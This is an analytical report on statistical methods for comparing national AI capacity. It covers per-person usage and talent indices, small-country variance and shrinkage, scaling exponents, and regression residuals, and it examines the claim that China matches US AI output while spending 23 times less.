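A country with 2% of global Claude use and 0.5% of the global working-age population has an index of 4. An index above 1 means that people there use Claude more than the world average. The index equals a country's use per working-age person divided by the same figure for the world. Leaving a large country such as China out of the world total would change every other country's index by the same factor, so their order would stay the same, but some countries close to 1 could move from above it to below it, or the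 reverse.

Anthropic's September 2025 index of Claude use, adjusted for working-age population, was 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada and 0.27 for India. India accounts for 5.8% of all Claude.ai use, more than any country except the United States, but ranks 101st of 116 countries after the adjustment. A company choosing a language for its next product might care more about India's total use, while a ministry worried about access should care more about the adjusted ranking.

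Income strongly predicts the index. Anthropic found that a 1% higher GDP per person goes with a 0.7% higher index. Singapore's GDP per person is about 34 times India's, so its index would be about 12 times as high if the relationship held exactly, but it is 17 times as high. This correlation does not show that money by itself makes people use Claude, because richer countries also tend to have better internet access and more office jobs.

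Anthropic's index covers only one company's product, so it is a limited measure of AI use in general. Its top five countries are Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. Israel was only 12th on Microsoft's list for the second half of 2025, and the Emirates, which lead that list by a wide margin, are not in Anthropic's top five. People in the Emirates may prefer other chatbots. Microsoft also counts someone who asks a chatbot one question in three months the same as someone who works with one all day, while Anthropic's index is based on the amount of use, so heavy users raise it more.

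### Concentration, breadth and the frontier

A high number of AI authors and inventors per person is good evidence that AI skills are concentrated in a country. Switzerland has about 1,100 of Zeki's top AI authors and inventors per million people, compared with about 650 in the United States and 35 in India. An employer in Switzerland, such as a hospital or a regulator, should find it easier to hire one if it can compete with salaries elsewhere.

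These national averages hide large differences within big countries. According to Anthropic (2026), Washington, DC, uses Claude 3.82 times as much as its share of the American population would suggest, and the five states with the most use account for half of the American total but only 38% of the working-age population. Singapore is a single city, so it would be fairer to compare it with San Francisco or Boston than with the whole United States, and it might well lose its lead in talent in that comparison.

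A high adoption rate shows that many people have at least tried AI, but not that the country can make it. South Korea's rate rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, and Microsoft links the rise to GPT-5, a model developed in California that was much better in Korean than the ones before it.

The ability to build a **frontier model**, a model at or near the highest capability reached so far, depends mostly on a country's total resources. A developer needs enough specialists, chips and money for one project, and the project is no smaller in a country with fewer people. If it took 2,000 top specialists, that would be a fifth of those Zeki counts in Switzerland and less than 1% of those in the United States.

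Microsoft's data fit this pattern. Its *Global AI Adoption 2025* reports that the United States leads in infrastructure and frontier models but ranked 24th in adoption. An earlier Microsoft report, cited in Middle East AI News' *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates*, found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200 (the United States, China, France, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Israel) and that the United States and China host 86% of the world's data centre capacity. The seven did not include the Emirates or Singapore, first and second in adoption, or Switzerland, first in talent per person.

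A low rate does not necessarily mean that a country lacks ability. India has 3.5 authors and inventors per 100,000 people, the lowest rate among the seven countries with data, but it has 50,460 of them in total, five times as many as Switzerland. If anything keeps them from building a large model, it is more likely to be a shortage of chips and money than a shortage of people.

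## Small countries and outputs that do not grow in proportion to size

Singapore ranks near the top of the per-person table of notable AI models because of a single model. In a small population, one model more or less makes a large difference to the rate. Even without such chance variation, per-person tables can mislead because some outputs grow faster or slower than population, so dividing by population doesn't fully remove the effect of size.

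### Why small places fill both ends of a list

*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes a map of kidney cancer rates in American counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural, lie in the Midwest, South and West, and are often next to each other, so clean air and fresh food are unlikely to explain the low rates. Both groups have small populations. In a county of 100 people, one cancer death is enough to move the county from the lowest group to the highest. Rates in small counties range from 0 to about 20 per 100,000, while those in the most populous counties are all close to 5.

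The equation in Wainer's title comes from the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, who published it in 1730:

standard error of an average = σ / √n

Here σ measures how much single cases vary and n is the number of cases. An average over four times as many cases therefore varies half as much.

Wainer's most expensive example is the American movement for smaller schools, which attracted large grants from the Gates Foundation and others. One argument for it was that small schools were unusually common among the best performers. Wainer and a colleague checked 1,662 Pennsylvania schools and found that the smallest 3% made up 12% of the top 50 in fifth-grade reading and 18% of the bottom 50.

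Readers of AI rankings usually see only the top of the list. Stanford's chart of notable models for 2025 shows eight places, including Singapore with one model, but omits the many small countries that produced none.

### An interval for one model

The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives a rough idea of how much luck could matter. A country that averages two notable models a year would have none in about 14% of years and three or more in about 32%. Analysts can also use the distribution to work back from an observed count to the range of long-run averages that fit it.

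A country of 0.7 million people, roughly Luxembourg's population, that produces one model in a year has a rate of 1.4 per million. At the 95% level, a count of one is consistent with a long-run average of 0.025 to 5.6 models a year, so the interval for the rate is about 0.04 to 8 per million. The United States, with the 50 models in Stanford's April figures, has a rate of 0.15 per million and an interval of about 0.11 to 0.19. The small country appears almost ten times as productive per person, but its long-run rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the American rate to more than 50 times that rate.

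Epoch AI's database is a list of models rather than a random sample, so a count of the models a country produced in 2025 has no sampling error. The count is still an uncertain measure of how good the country is at producing models, because a delayed release or a model that just misses a benchmark record would change the count without any change in the country's ability. If anything, the Poisson intervals are too narrow. Models are not independent events, since one laboratory often releases several, and late additions to the database also change the counts.

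Chance matters much less when counts are large. Switzerland's count of 9,980 AI authors and inventors has an interval of only about 2% either way, so Zeki's coverage is a much bigger concern there. Luxembourg, with about 80 AI patent grants, falls in between. Its rate of 12.3 per 100,000 has an interval of roughly 10 to 15, which is clearly above China's 7.0 but too wide to show whether Luxembourg is behind South Korea, at 14.3.

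### Averages, cut-offs and shrinkage

The simplest remedy is to add up several years. If the country of 0.7 million produced one model a year for five years, its average would still be 1.4 per million, but the interval would narrow to about 0.5 to 3.3. However, the average describes the past, and five years is a very long time in AI. If a country had just built its first serious laboratory, the new output would raise its average only slightly.

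Another remedy is to leave out countries below a minimum size. This is easy to explain, but the choice of cut-off is arbitrary. One million people, for example, would exclude Luxembourg and keep Estonia. A minimum output count would be more logical, since the number of events determines how unstable a rate is. The CDC, the American public health agency, similarly notes that a community's cancer rate may look high even though it has few cases. However, a minimum count removes countries with low output and keeps those that just passed the threshold by luck.

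**Shrinkage** keeps every country and pulls its rate towards the average, with a stronger pull where there is less evidence. A simple version is

adjusted rate = (Y + rK) / (N + K)

where Y is the country's count, N its population and r the average rate. In effect, the formula gives each country K extra people who perform at the average rate. Suppose r is 0.1 models per million and K is 10 million (both invented). The small country's rate falls from 1.4 to 2/10.7, or 0.19 per million, while the American rate goes from 0.147 to 0.146. The small country is still ahead, but only by about 30%. Statisticians estimate K from the data. If countries differ by much more than chance would produce, K is small and the rates hardly move.

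MacDermott, Scarrott and Ferguson (2025), in *Bayes-ically fair*, used a fuller version to rank countries by Olympic medals per person. Their model treats the number of medal-winning athletes as a Poisson count and learns the spread of national rates from all competing countries, including those without medals. These are their results for the 2024 Games in Paris:

| Country | Medals | Medals per million | After shrinkage | 95% interval |
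|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada | 2 | 17.09 | 2.42 | 0.34–8.16 |
| Dominica | 1 | 15.15 | 1.10 | 0.06–5.64 |
| Saint Lucia | 2 | 11.11 | 0.96 | 0.05–4.98 |
| New Zealand | 20 | 3.84 | 3.31 | 2.05–4.89 |
| United States | 126 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.29–0.41 |

Grenada drops from first to fifth, and New Zealand takes the lead. Saint Lucia's rate shrinks more than Grenada's, partly because one sprinter won both of Saint Lucia's medals, while two athletes won Grenada's. Similarly, two notable models from one laboratory would be weaker evidence of a country's broad ability than two from separate laboratories.

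This method depends on some hidden judgements. MacDermott and colleagues order countries by their average rank across simulations; if they used the median rank, Grenada would come second. They also had to choose a distribution for national rates, although the alternatives they tried left the same countries in the top ten. For AI, the hardest choice would be which group's average to pull each country towards. Luxembourg would lose more if pulled towards the world average than towards the average of rich European countries, and there are decent arguments for both.

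### Ranking by how improbable a result is

*Population-adjusted national rankings in the Olympics* (Duncan and Parece, 2024) gives two reasons why ranking countries by medals per person favors very small ones. At the Tokyo Games, China had 42,500 times as many people as San Marino, the smallest country to win a medal, so it would have needed 42,500 medals to match each one San Marino won. The entry rules limited any country to 579. The many tiny countries also have millions of inhabitants between them, so at least one will probably win a medal and top the per-person table.

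Their method starts from an imaginary world in which everyone in a medal-winning country has the same chance of winning. A country's expected number of medals is then its share of the total population multiplied by the number of medals. For the United States in Tokyo this came to about 50. It won 113, and the probability of winning that many or more by chance was about 5 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The ranking index U is the number of powers of ten in that improbability:

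U = −log₁₀(probability of doing at least this well)

The United States scored 15.3. New Zealand was expected to win 0.8 medals but won 20, which gave it a score of 21.1. San Marino ranked first in medals per person but 16th on this score, with 7.7.

A similar calculation is possible for the revised counts of notable models, using the whole world's population and the 107 credits in Stanford's chart:

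| Country | Models, 2025 | Per 10 million people (95% interval) | Expected | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 1.73 (1.3–2.2) | 4.5 | 51 |
| South Korea | 8 | 1.55 (0.7–3.0) | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| China | 35 | 0.25 (0.17–0.35) | 19 | 4.0 |
| Singapore | 1 | 1.66 (0.04–9.2) | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0.14 (0.004–0.8) | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The top three countries in the per-person ranking have nearly equal rates, but the evidence that they outperform the world average is not equally strong. A country of Singapore's size that produced models at the world average rate per person would still have at least one about 8% of the time. At that same rate, the chance of South Korea's eight models would be one in two million.

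However, U behaves like a p-value, the statistic scientists use to judge whether a result could be due to chance, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. It therefore doesn't measure how good a country is. If the United States had twice the people and twice the medals in Tokyo, its medals per person would be the same, but its U would rise from about 15 to 34 and it would move from sixth to first. Duncan and Parece tested their index for fairness and found that countries of very different sizes get almost the same score when each wins exactly its expected number of medals. The bias toward large countries appears when countries do better than expected. So U is useful for deciding whether a small country's high rate deserves attention, but a shrunken rate is better for estimating how high that rate really is.

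### When output does not grow in proportion

All of these remedies assume that, luck aside, a country with twice the people should have twice the output. A more general assumption is

Y = aN^β

where Y is the output, N the population, a a constant and β the **scaling exponent**. Dividing both sides by N gives the rate, Y/N = aN^(β−1). If β is 1, the rate is the same at every size. If β is 1.2, a country 100 times larger should have a rate 100^0.2, or 2.5, times higher without being any better at the activity. If β is 0.8, its rate should be only 40% as high. A per-person table favours large countries when β is above 1 and small ones when it is below 1.

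Most of the evidence on β comes from cities. *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* recounts that in 2007 Luís Bettencourt and his colleagues used data from the United States, Germany and China to propose that urban quantities fall into three classes. Road surface and other infrastructure have exponents below 1 because people share them. Housing and household electricity use have exponents close to 1. Income and patents have exponents above 1 because they depend on people interacting. *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2010) argues that per-capita indicators therefore mix an effect common to all cities with whatever is special about one of them.

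*Urban Geography and Scaling of Contemporary Indian Cities* (2018) shows how large and how uncertain the exponents can be. For patents, the estimate of β is 1.53, with an interval of 1.40 to 1.70, so a city ten times larger would have about 3.4 times as many patents per person. For GDP, the estimate is 1.12, but with data for only 13 cities, the interval runs from 0.90 to 1.35 and includes 1, the value for proportional growth.

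Countries may scale differently from cities. An engineer in Mumbai may gain from having many other engineers there, but it is less obvious what she gains from those in Delhi. Katz (2016) examines larger units in *What Is a Complex Innovation System?* and reports an exponent of 1.27 between the number of papers in a scientific field and their citations, so a field twice as large receives about 2.4 times as many citations. Across EU countries, the exponent between GDP and research spending was about 1.25 in the early 1980s and fell to nearly 1.0 after the Single European Act of 1986. Across Chinese provinces, the same exponent rose from 0.86 in 1995 to about 1.25 in 2002.

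These shifts make it hard to treat β as a law of nature. It can change within a decade, perhaps because of policy, and it depends on the counting method. When Katz used a classification that can put the same paper in several fields, the citation exponent dropped to 0.96.

None of these studies estimates β for AI, and this report's data are too limited to estimate it reliably. A quick fit of the formula to the number of AI authors and inventors in the seven countries with data gives an exponent of 0.57, with an interval from about 0.05 to 1.1. Excluding India raises the exponent to 0.85 and widens the interval. The fit can't separate size from income, because India is both the most populous of the seven and the poorest, and three of the others are in the comparison because they are small and rich. Counts of notable models are even less suitable, because most countries have none. The logarithm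 of zero is undefined, and leaving those countries out distorts the slope.

The uncertainty matters because β can change which country ranks higher. The invented country Norland has 20 times Quill's population and 6.7 times its AI papers. With β at 1, Quill's paper output, adjusted for population, is three times Norland's. With β at 1.2, it is about 5.5 times Norland's. If β is below about 0.63, Norland ranks higher.

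Even if β were measured well, analysts would still have to decide whether to correct for it. The bibliometrician Anthony van Raan objected that such corrections "punish" research groups for having grown large. Katz (2005), in *Indicators for Complex Innovation Systems*, replied that by this logic nobody should divide citations by papers either. Both positions have merit, and the choice depends on what the ranking is for. If size makes a country's researchers more productive, a rival or an investor should count that advantage in full, but a minister who wants to know whether national policy is working should remove it, because policy cannot turn a small country into a large one.

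### Residuals instead of division

Correcting for β amounts to comparing a country's result with the result expected for its size. One fits a line through the data for all countries and ranks them by their **residuals**, which measure how far each country is above or below the line. The expected result can also be based on factors other than population.

The World Bank study mentioned earlier, Mandon (2025), in *Beyond the AI Divide*, does this for the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. It predicts each country's 2023 score from the complexity of its economy, a measure of how diverse and sophisticated its exports and research papers are. Mandon merged complexity scores for trade and for research into one number between 0 and 1, which left 125 countries with complete data, and fitted

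preparedness = α + β × complexity + residual

by weighted least squares, so that populous countries had more influence on the line. (This β is an ordinary slope, not a scaling exponent.) Complexity accounts for 70% of the variation in preparedness, or 79% without the weights. To count as an "overperformer", a country needs a positive residual and a score above a threshold for its income group, which is 0.7 for the global list. Ten countries and territories made that list, including Singapore and South Korea.

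| Country | Actual score | Predicted score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.801 | 0.660 | +0.141 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.628 | 0.500 | +0.128 |
| China | 0.635 | 0.533 | +0.102 |
| South Korea | 0.727 | 0.635 | +0.092 |
| India | 0.493 | 0.471 | +0.022 |
| United States | 0.771 | 0.803 | −0.032 |
| Switzerland | 0.757 | 0.798 | −0.041 |
| United Kingdom | 0.731 | 0.792 | −0.061 |

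The United Arab Emirates has the second-largest residual of the eight but misses the list because its score is below 0.7. The United States has the most complex economy in the data, and its predicted score is higher than any country's actual score, so it would have had to outscore Singapore to overperform. A curve that flattens near the top might be a fairer basis for judging the United States.

The predictions seem to come from separate lines for different income groups, so the residuals for China and India are not strictly comparable with Singapore's. Mandon calls both countries local overperformers in the text but marks them "No" in the appendix. Brazil is marked "Yes" in the appendix, although its score is well below its prediction and Mandon calls it an underperformer in the text. Because the labels are inconsistent, the scores are more useful.

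A larger problem is that a residual contains everything the prediction leaves out, including measurement error as well as good policy. Countries that export mainly oil and minerals have low complexity scores and therefore low predictions, which probably inflates the residual for Kazakhstan (+0.160) and perhaps for the Emirates. The prediction can also include some of the effect of policy that the residual is supposed to reveal. If Switzerland's investment in research made its economy more complex, that investment also raised the prediction against which Switzerland is judged.

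Residuals work tolerably well for an index that scores every country and has fairly even scatter around the fitted line. Duncan and Parece rejected them for Olympic medals because the scatter changes so much with population that the same residual means something different for each country. Counts of notable models have the same problem. Residuals are better suited to counts of papers and researchers, at least for countries that have thousands of them.

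### City-states and city regions

Singapore is a single city, so American city regions are a fairer comparison for it than the whole United States, and the choice of comparison can reverse a ranking.

Suppose Norland's largest city has 5 million people, as many as all of Quill, and writes 6,000 of the country's 20,000 AI papers. Quill has 60 papers per 100,000 people, which is three times Norland's national rate but half the city's rate of 120.

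That city has no obvious boundary. If it also included suburbs with 3 million people and 300 papers, its rate would fall to 79. Research on cities has repeatedly run into this problem. *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum*, a study of American settlements, finds that for quantities with exponents below 1, extending a city into its thinly populated fringe often brings the exponent closer to 1. In *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2026) built a worldwide dataset from satellite images because inconsistent definitions of cities had limited earlier work. An AI ranking of city regions would also need a common definition, plus addresses for the authors and laboratories it counts.

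A comparison between small countries and regions of large ones would also have to avoid selecting only the most successful regions. A large country has dozens of regions the size of Singapore, and the best of them will look good partly through luck, for the same reason that the best small schools did. Comparing Singapore with every American city region of 4 to 8 million people would be fairer than comparing it with San Francisco alone.

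The comparison with cities suits questions about where talent gathers or where a company should open an office. It makes less sense for questions about government, because Singapore, unlike San Francisco, sets its own immigration rules, funds its own universities and can pass national laws on AI.

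## Dividing by spending

A country's AI output can be divided by its GDP or by its spending on AI. Output per dollar of AI spending is the basis for one of the most repeated claims of 2026, that China has nearly caught up with the United States while spending 23 times less. Most of that difference comes from spending that the figures leave out.

### Investment as a share of GDP

Figures for national AI investment usually come from the economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which takes them from the data company Quid. In that chapter, **private AI investment** means venture capital, private equity and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The table divides these amounts by each country's 2024 GDP. The percentages for 2013–25 divide thirteen years of investment by one year of GDP, so they are useful only for comparing countries.

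| Country | Investment, 2025 ($ billions) | Share of GDP | Investment, 2013–25 ($ billions) | Relative to one year's GDP | Rank for 2013–25, total → share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 0.99% | 757.3 | 2.61% | 1 → 1 |
| China | 12.4 | 0.07% | 131.8 | 0.70% | 2 → 5 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 0.16% | 34.1 | 0.95% | 3 → 3 |
| India | 4.1 | 0.10% | 15.4 | 0.39% | 4 → 8 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 0.09% | 10.8 | 0.57% | 5 → 6 |
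| Singapore | 1.8 | 0.33% | 9.1 | 1.65% | 6 → 2 |
| Switzerland | under 1.0 | under 0.11% | 4.7 | 0.50% | 7 → 7 |
| United Arab Emirates | under 1.0 | under 0.18% | 4.2 | 0.79% | 8 → 4 |

The United States is first either way, so its lead in private investment is not just due to its large economy. Israel, which is not one of the eight, would be ahead of it for 2013–25, at about 3.4%. Singapore moves up four places and India moves down four. However, one large deal can substantially change Singapore's share for a single year. Investors made 28 AI deals of more than $1 billion worldwide in 2025, and one more of that size in Singapore would have raised its share from 0.33% to above 0.5%.

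Stanford HAI counts AI investment in the country where the company is based, not where the investor is. For example, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, is a founding partner of Stargate, a project to build data centres across the United States. Any money MGX puts into American companies counts towards the American figure rather than the Emirates'. Investment as a share of GDP is therefore better evidence of how attractive a country's AI companies are to investors than of how much the country itself is willing to spend, although people often read it as a measure of national effort.

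### The 23-to-1 claim

TNW's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) refers to a 2.7% gap on a chatbot leaderboard. The United States spent $285.9 billion and China $12.4 billion, a 23-fold difference. Dividing the April counts of 50 American and 30 Chinese notable models by these amounts gives 0.17 models per billion dollars for the United States and 2.4 for China, a 14-fold difference.

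The model counts are not the main problem, because the difference is still about 14-fold with the revised counts of 59 and 35. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a January copy of the same database, with 45 American and 31 Chinese models. With those counts, the difference is 16-fold.

Applying the measure to other countries is a quick way to test it. With the revised counts, South Korea made 4.5 notable models per billion dollars of private investment, compared with 2.8 for China, 0.5 for Singapore, and about 0.2 each for Britain and the United States. Large Korean companies pay for their models out of their own revenue, which private investment does not include, and this is a more likely explanation for South Korea's high figure than Korean developers being more than 20 times as efficient as American ones.

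The same is true of the big developers in both rival countries. Google had 14 notable models in 2025 and can pay for them from its profits. In China, Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, made capital investments of 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026). That is about $18 billion, mostly for cloud computing and data centres, and it exceeds the $12.4 billion recorded for the whole of China. Dividing all notable models by private investment therefore credits these companies' models to money that investors put into other companies.

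The investment figures also leave out state money, which affects China far more than the United States. Chinese authorities invest through **guidance funds**, which are meant to earn a return and to further the state's industrial plans. Stanford HAI warns that these funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag 2025) reports the same sum for a single decade, which would be $18 billion a year, more than China's private investment in 2025. The American government invests much less. Stanford HAI's policy chapter puts federal AI contracts and grants at $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024, or $1.7 billion a year.

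Over the longer period, the United States had 5.7 times as much private investment as China. Adding government money for both countries lowers the ratio to about 2.5. The years don't match exactly, and some deals may be in both totals, but the result is far below 23.

Even databases of private funding differ widely on China. Haag also reports the OECD's figures for venture capital in AI companies from 2012 to 2024, which are $598 billion for the United States and $276 billion for China, or 2.2 to 1. Quid's figures for 2013 to 2024 are about $471 billion and $119 billion, or 3.9 to 1. The OECD's total is about a quarter higher than Quid's for the United States but more than twice Quid's for China.

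The American figure, by contrast, includes a lot of money that did not pay for the models of 2025. Only $143 billion of the world's $345 billion in private AI investment went to the category that covers models, infrastructure, research and governance. The rest went to companies in fields such as medicine, data management and cybersecurity. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in March 2025, three times the Chinese total, but its computing bill for the year was $16.3 billion, about half of it for inference (running finished models for users). Anthropic's bill was $6.8 billion, about 40% of it for inference. Counting inference therefore makes a company with more customers look less efficient at making models.

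### Fuller estimates of Chinese spending

No one publishes how much each country spends on developing models. The best substitute is capital expenditure, or capex, the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres.

For China in 2025, several estimates fall close together:

- The rating agency Moody's puts the capex of the leading technology companies at about $65 billion, as Caixin Global (2026) reported.
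- Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects 932 billion yuan for 2026, a rise of 103%, which implies about 459 billion yuan in 2025, or $64 billion.
- A team at Renmin University expected the big technology and telecoms companies to invest 490 billion yuan, or $68 billion, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*.

These estimates cover many of the same companies, so their agreement is only limited evidence that they are accurate. Bank of America's forecast, reported by Tech Wire Asia (2025), was higher, at $84–98 billion, because it included $56 billion from the government.

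On the American side, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) puts spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $359 billion. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reaches nearly $500 billion by adding Oracle and counting new finance leases, which some companies leave out of the capital spending they announce. Goujon and colleagues estimate that American companies outspent Chinese ones by 10 to 1 on data-centre infrastructure alone.

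The table shows the same calculation with these figures. The last column is the spending ratio multiplied by 0.6, the ratio of Chinese to American notable models.

| Spending counted, 2025 | United States | China | US spending relative to China's | China's lead in models per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | $286 billion | $12 billion | 23 | 14 |
| Data-centre infrastructure | – | – | 10 | 6 |
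| Capex, five US companies with leases | almost $500 billion | $65 billion | about 7.5 | about 4.5 |
| Capex, four US companies | $359 billion | $65 billion | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Capex as in the third row, with Chinese government money | almost $500 billion | $84–98 billion | 5–6 | 3–3.6 |

So China still produces more notable models per dollar on every version, but by a factor of three to six. In the new figures, China's spending of $65 billion is 0.35% of its GDP, five times the share in the earlier table, and the American share rises to about 1.7%.

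Capex is a flawed denominator too. It leaves out salaries and electricity, and it includes data centres for cloud customers whose work is unrelated to AI. Adding private investment to it would be worse, because that would count some money twice. For example, an investor gives money to OpenAI, OpenAI rents computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company uses the rent to build data centres.

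Spending also does not always produce usable capacity. Haag cites local reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were idle, partly because officials and companies had built centres that did not suit the market. Counting the money spent on idle capacity is reasonable for judging whether China's state spends well, but it makes Chinese laboratories look less efficient than they are.

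### Converting yuan into dollars

These comparisons all convert yuan at the market exchange rate, which was about 7.2 yuan to the dollar in 2025. A yuan buys more in China than its dollar equivalent buys in the United States, because rents, meals and most wages are lower in China. **Purchasing power parity** (PPP) is a conversion rate that corrects for this, based on what the same basket of goods costs in each country. The World Bank estimates China's PPP rate at roughly half the market rate, so this section uses 3.6 yuan to the dollar.

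Neither the market exchange rate nor PPP suits a whole AI budget. A Chinese company that imports an American chip pays the world price, so the market rate is right for that purchase. It may even overstate what the company's money buys, since export controls presumably make the best chips more expensive in China. PPP is better for the wages of construction workers and ordinary staff. Star researchers' pay falls somewhere in between, because a laboratory in Beijing may have to compete with offers from California.

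A **blended conversion** applies each rate to its own part of the budget:

dollars = Y × (m/E + (1 − m)/P)

Here Y is the spending in yuan, m the share spent at world prices, E the market rate and P the PPP rate. Suppose a Chinese laboratory spends 7.2 billion yuan, 60% of it on imported chips:

- At the market rate, the budget is worth $1.0 billion.
- At PPP, it is worth $2.0 billion.
- With the blend, the chips come to 4.32 ÷ 7.2 = $0.6 billion and the rest to 2.88 ÷ 3.6 = $0.8 billion, for a total of $1.4 billion.

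The 60% is an assumption, but the result is not very sensitive to it. With 80% on chips the total would be $1.2 billion, and with 40% it would be $1.6 billion.

Applied to China's $65 billion of capex in 2025, the three methods give the following.

| Conversion | China's capex | US capex relative to China's | China's lead in models per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rate | $65 billion | about 7.5 | about 4.5 |
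| Blended | $91 billion | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| PPP | $130 billion | 3.8 | 2.3 |

There is some direct evidence that building is cheaper in China. Caixin Global's summary of the Moody's report mentions lower costs per megawatt, partly because land and construction are cheap. Wallstreetcn's *AI大战* reports that Goldman Sachs gives the same reason, along with state-led investment, for why China had data-centre capacity equal to 60% of America's in mid-2025 despite much lower capex. But that capacity took many years to build and much of it is not for AI, so the 60% doesn't show how much cheaper an AI data centre is in China.

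Shares of GDP avoid this problem if investment and GDP are converted at the same rate, because the rate cancels out. Dividing investment at market rates by GDP at PPP would wrongly halve China's share.

### The lag between spending and output

A model released in early 2025 ran on chips bought earlier, and money raised in December 2025 could not have paid for it. This delay between spending and release would hardly matter if spending were constant, but American private investment grew by 160% in 2025 and Chinese private investment by 32%. Dividing by same-year spending therefore penalizes the United States because its investment grew faster.

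Those growth rates imply that investment in 2024 was about $110 billion in the United States and $9.4 billion in China. Dividing the number of 2025 models by 2024 investment gives 0.45 models per billion dollars for the United States and 3.2 for China. A one-year lag therefore cuts China's lead from 14-fold to 7-fold, before any correction for investment missing from the data.

Data-centre spending shows the same effect. Goujon and colleagues estimate that the United States outspent China by only 5 to 1 in 2022 and 2023. If that spending paid for the models of 2025, China would have produced three times as many models per dollar as the United States, or about twice as many with the blended conversion. Two years is probably too long a lag for salaries and too short for some buildings. A more careful calculation would spread each asset's cost over the years it is used, but Chinese companies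 in particular do not publish detailed enough accounts for this.

Counting announced deals as current spending can make the mismatch worse, because it divides today's models by money that will pay for future ones. In September 2025, OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle that begins in 2027. By Moody's count, six American companies have over $820 billion in data-centre leases that have yet to start.

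### Average and marginal returns

Models per dollar is an **average return**, total output divided by total spending. A government or company deciding whether to spend more needs the **marginal return**, the extra output from the next dollar. Suppose a country gets 30 notable models from its first $10 billion and five from its second $10 billion. Its average is 1.75 models per billion dollars, but the second $10 billion produced only 0.5 per billion.

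China's high average return on AI spending does not show that more money would bring the same return, or that China needs no more. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." For a company like DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, an extra billion dollars might buy something the earlier billions could not. But extra money does not help if companies cannot buy what they need. Rhodium Group attributes a fall in Tencent's capital spending in 2025 to difficulty in getting chips.

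Counting models also hides what the American money was for. If a new frontier model costs $1 billion and a good follower costs $50 million, a country that spends $1 billion on 20 followers counts as 20 times as productive as one that spends the same sum on a single frontier model. Goujon and colleagues find that every model to advance the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models came three to fourteen months behind. They list distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) among the ways Chinese developers have kept up. Some of what looks like Chinese efficiency is therefore a saving made possible by American spending. The saving is real, and following may be sensible for a country that only wants good models cheaply, but a country that wanted to lead could not rely on it.

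### The price of a scientific paper

Science-policy researchers had trouble with this kind of ratio long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Macro-level Indicators of the Relations between Research Funding and Research Output*, Leydesdorff and Wagner (2009) divided public research spending, converted at PPP, by the number of papers in the *Science Citation Index*. They first counted only university research, then added research in government institutes. Five of the eight countries had data, from around 2007, and their results were as follows.

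| Country | Cost per paper, universities and government | Cost per paper, universities only |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $316,000 | $175,000 |
| South Korea | $285,000 | $132,000 |
| China | $281,000 | $90,000 |
| Singapore | $256,000 | $179,000 |
| United Kingdom | $170,000 | $123,000 |

An American paper cost 12% more than a Chinese one by the wider measure and almost twice as much by the narrower one. The narrower measure makes Chinese papers look too cheap because it counts the many papers written by institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences but leaves out the institutes' budgets. The 23-to-1 claim has the same error, on a larger scale. The wider measure is also biased, because it includes some government laboratories that work on defence or other missions and have little reason to publish. British papers cost less than American ones by both measures, so that finding is much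 more reliable.

Leydesdorff and Wagner also found that countries, above all the United States, had to spend more over time to keep the same share of the world's papers, which they describe as a rising marginal cost. Some of this rise comes from measuring output as a share. When China publishes more, every other country's share falls, even if its researchers are as productive as before. Leydesdorff and Wagner do not claim that the spending caused the output, and note that rich countries may simply be able to afford more research.

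A cost per paper handles only one input and one output. **Data envelopment analysis** (DEA) can handle several of each. It gives each country a score between 0 and 1:

efficiency = weighted sum of outputs ÷ weighted sum of inputs

For each country, the method picks the weights that give it the highest possible score, on the condition that no country would score above 1 with the same weights. Countries that score 1 form the "frontier", and the others' scores show how far they are from it.

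Of the two invented countries from earlier, Norland produces 2.0 papers per $1 million and Quill produces 1.5, so with money as the only input, Norland scores 1 and Quill scores 0.75. If AI chips are added as a second input, Quill can put all its weight on chips, because it produces 60 papers per 100 chips and Norland produces 40. Both countries then score 1.

DEA doesn't require analysts to decide how many chips are worth a million dollars, but as the number of inputs and outputs grows, it rates more countries "efficient". With eight countries and half a dozen indicators, nearly all of them could get that rating. DEA is also very sensitive to errors in the best performers' data. If an analyst used the incomplete figure of $12.4 billion as China's total AI spending, China would help to set the frontier, and the omitted spending would lower the scores of the countries measured against it.

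## Dividing by computing power

Dividing AI output by computing power avoids the exchange rates and gaps in data on state funding that complicate comparisons by spending, because an arithmetic operation is the same in every country. Comparisons between models can use **training compute**, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Comparisons between countries are better suited to **installed compute**, the capacity of the AI chips that a country hosts or its firms own. Estimates of installed compute vary so much that China's lead over the United States in notable models per unit of compute ranges from 1.4-fold to 7-fold.

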